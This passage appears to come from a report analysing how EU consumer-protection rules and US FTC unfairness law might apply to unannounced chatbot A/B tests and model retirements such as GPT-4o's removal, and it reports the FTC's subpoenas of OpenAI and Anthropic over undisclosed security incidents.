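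Unannounced A/B tests seem hard to reconcile with these rules. If the new version changes the service more than is necessary to keep it in conformity, the business has to inform the consumers who receive it, even if the harm is minor. The article contains no exception for changes that reach only 1% of users or last only a week.

The article might apply to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. If losing the model did more than minor harm to a subscriber's use of ChatGPT, removing it without warning would not have met the advance notice requirement. OpenAI then restored the model for subscribers at no extra charge, which resembled the exception for letting users keep the old version. Free users had to buy a subscription to get it back, so the exception would not have applied to them. The directive can protect free users, because it generally also applies when people provide personal data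 instead of money.

But a court would have to decide whether the harm was more than minor. The directive's introductory text says the court should judge this objectively, based on the nature and purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its kind. A subscriber who missed GPT-4o's warmth might struggle to meet that test, as might someone who lost one useful answer in an update that improved the service for most people.

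The right to leave is also a limited remedy. It helps someone with a year's subscription more than someone who can cancel next week, and people can use it only if they know the service has changed. Other parts of the directive provide for repairs, price reductions and refunds when a service fails to conform, and leave damages to national law.

Marta probably couldn't use these rules, because she checks the schedule for her bakery. The directive defines a consumer as a person acting for purposes outside their trade or business, so she would qualify only if her country had extended the rules to small firms. Tom has no contract with the provider.

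Unlike European law, the companies' published rules on retiring models favor businesses and developers who use the API. These customers get a stated minimum notice, while people who use the apps do not. Consumers in Europe have a legal right to notice of harmful changes, which the companies' rules don't give them, while a small business has to rely mostly on its contract. The companies' minimum notice also covers only retirements, whereas Article 19 could cover a rewritten system prompt or a lower reasoning setting if the change does enough harm.

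### The American investigation

The United States has no close federal equivalent of Article 19 for chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

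A secret test on random users could meet the second condition, since people can't avoid a risk they don't know about. The company would often have the stronger case on the third, because careful staging protects far more people than it harms. Its defense would be weaker if it kept a faulty version running to save money, or knew about a serious fault and told nobody.

The FTC is now examining OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American AI developers discussed here. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

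Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an account from a person familiar with the matter, who said each FTC subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify about their products. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also links the subpoenas to public concern about the risks of advanced models.

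No reports so far suggest that the FTC is looking at who gets updates first, but the request for marketing materials could still matter to users in test groups. If a company advertises one level of quality and quietly gives some subscribers a lower one, the FTC can ask whether the advertising was deceptive without deciding whether the experiment was fair.
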